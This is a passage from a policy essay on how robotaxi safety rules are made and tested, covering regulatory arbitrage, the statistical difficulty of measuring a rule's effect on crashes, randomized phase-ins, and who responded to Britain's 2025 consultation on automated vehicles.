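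Some scholars expect this choice to favor weak regulation. Roussou and colleagues cite a 2018 prediction that developers will seek the places with the least oversight, and Chen and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom. The record is mixed. Waymo opened first in Arizona, and Pony.ai left California after its trouble with the DMV. But Waymo now runs its largest fleets in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so a rich market can outweigh strict rules.

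Governments often write rules after a bad spell, as California did after the events of 2023 in San Francisco. Crashes would probably have fallen from an unusual peak even without the rule, so a simple before-and-after study would wrongly attribute the whole fall to it.

The small number of crashes also limits what a study can detect. Suppose a new California rule cut Waymo's injury crashes by a fifth, from about 0.75 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a study would need roughly 350 crashes before the rule and 280 after it, or about 470 million miles in each period. At 34 million miles a quarter, each period would last three and a half years, and Waymo would have replaced its software many times over the full seven. A study could detect a halving of crashes with about six months of data from each period, but few rules are likely to have that effect on a fleet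 that already crashes much less than human drivers.

The effects may also change as automated cars become more common. Butilă and colleagues cite a 2025 study of freeway merging in which automated cars did not improve safety until they made up more than 20% of traffic. In other work they review, network delays rose by roughly 4% to 18% when 10% to 50% of vehicles were automated. A rule that looks harmless in a pilot of 100 cars could therefore have quite different results in a city with 20,000.

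Researchers could get answers sooner by studying narrower outcomes, such as how long emergency dispatchers wait for a company to answer their calls. California's 30-second requirement of July 2026 should shorten those waits. Dispatchers call often enough for a study to compare waits before and after that date, in California and in states without the requirement. If waits fell only in California, the rule would be the likely cause. If they fell everywhere, Waymo might have improved a single national call center, either because of California's rule or for its own reasons, and investigators could ask which.

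### The replies

Defenders of the current rules answer that rules have to come before the evidence. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* describes a growing awareness that developers must test on real roads even when full validation is not yet possible. A government that issued no permits until it had proof that its permit system worked would never get that proof. Some respondents to Britain's 2025 call for evidence proposed that officials first check whether a company had followed good engineering practice, then compare its cars with human drivers as road data accumulated.

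This justifies adopting a rule before it has been tested, but not leaving it untested afterwards. Britain's planned annual report may not be enough to test its safety principles. According to DAC Beachcroft, the report will judge the self-driving fleet against those principles. That can show whether cars follow them, but a fleet could follow all ten and still injure more people than expected. To test the principles, the report would also have to check whether companies that score well on them crash less than companies that score badly.

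Permits generate a lot of data about cars, such as California's 9 million test miles, but testing a rule requires knowing what would have happened without it. A regulator could find this out by phasing the rule in. If it wanted robotaxis to drive at no more than 15 mph near schools in the mornings, it could start with half the schools, chosen at random, and compare how often cars came dangerously close to children in the two groups. Companies might object to different limits on similar streets, but their software already handles streets with different speed limits.

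Supporters of light regulation point out that it has coincided with low crash rates. This is true of Waymo in Phoenix, where its cars crash less than human drivers do even though Arizona did not examine their software. But Arizona's approach was equally light in 2018, when Uber was testing in Tempe with one distracted safety driver and emergency braking suppressed. Permit reviews are meant to catch careless companies, so a careful company's record is a poor test of whether reviews are worthwhile. Nobody can say how many dangerous systems California's permits have kept off the road, because those systems never carried passengers.

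### Who took part in writing the rules

Untested rules depend heavily on the judgment of the people consulted. The Department for Transport's summary of the 2025 call, *Automated vehicles*, lists 80 responses, 15 from individuals and 65 from organizations. Safety and road user groups sent 11; research, consultancy and professional bodies sent ten; and insurers sent nine. Developers or manufacturers sent seven, and trade bodies sent another seven. The department classed no responses as academic or as coming from a disability group.

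The count of zero academics probably understates their participation, since some may have answered as individuals or through a professional body. The call also ran from June to September, when many universities are on vacation. Still, respondents complained that there is no practical, evidence-backed method for comparing automated cars with human drivers at scale, and university researchers are among the people best placed to develop one.

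The absence of disability groups may matter more. The London Assembly found that the cars on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible, and that operators propose to run them without a driver who could help passengers get in. A blind passenger may also need help finding the car. Crash statistics would not reveal either problem, so officials depend on the people affected to report them.

California's rules went through more rounds of review. The DMV published a draft in August 2024, held a workshop that October and a formal hearing in June 2025, then changed the text twice in response to comments before adopting it in April 2026. Twenty months is a long time to write rules for software that changes every few weeks, but repeated rounds let critics see whether officials have answered them.

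Local officials have also dealt with problems that crash rates leave out. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the operators' safety claims in testimony to the London Assembly. One official's testimony cannot overturn the crash data, but the city's firefighters, police and traffic managers had to work around stopped cars. Their British counterparts, including local councils and a highway authority, sent only seven of the 80 responses.
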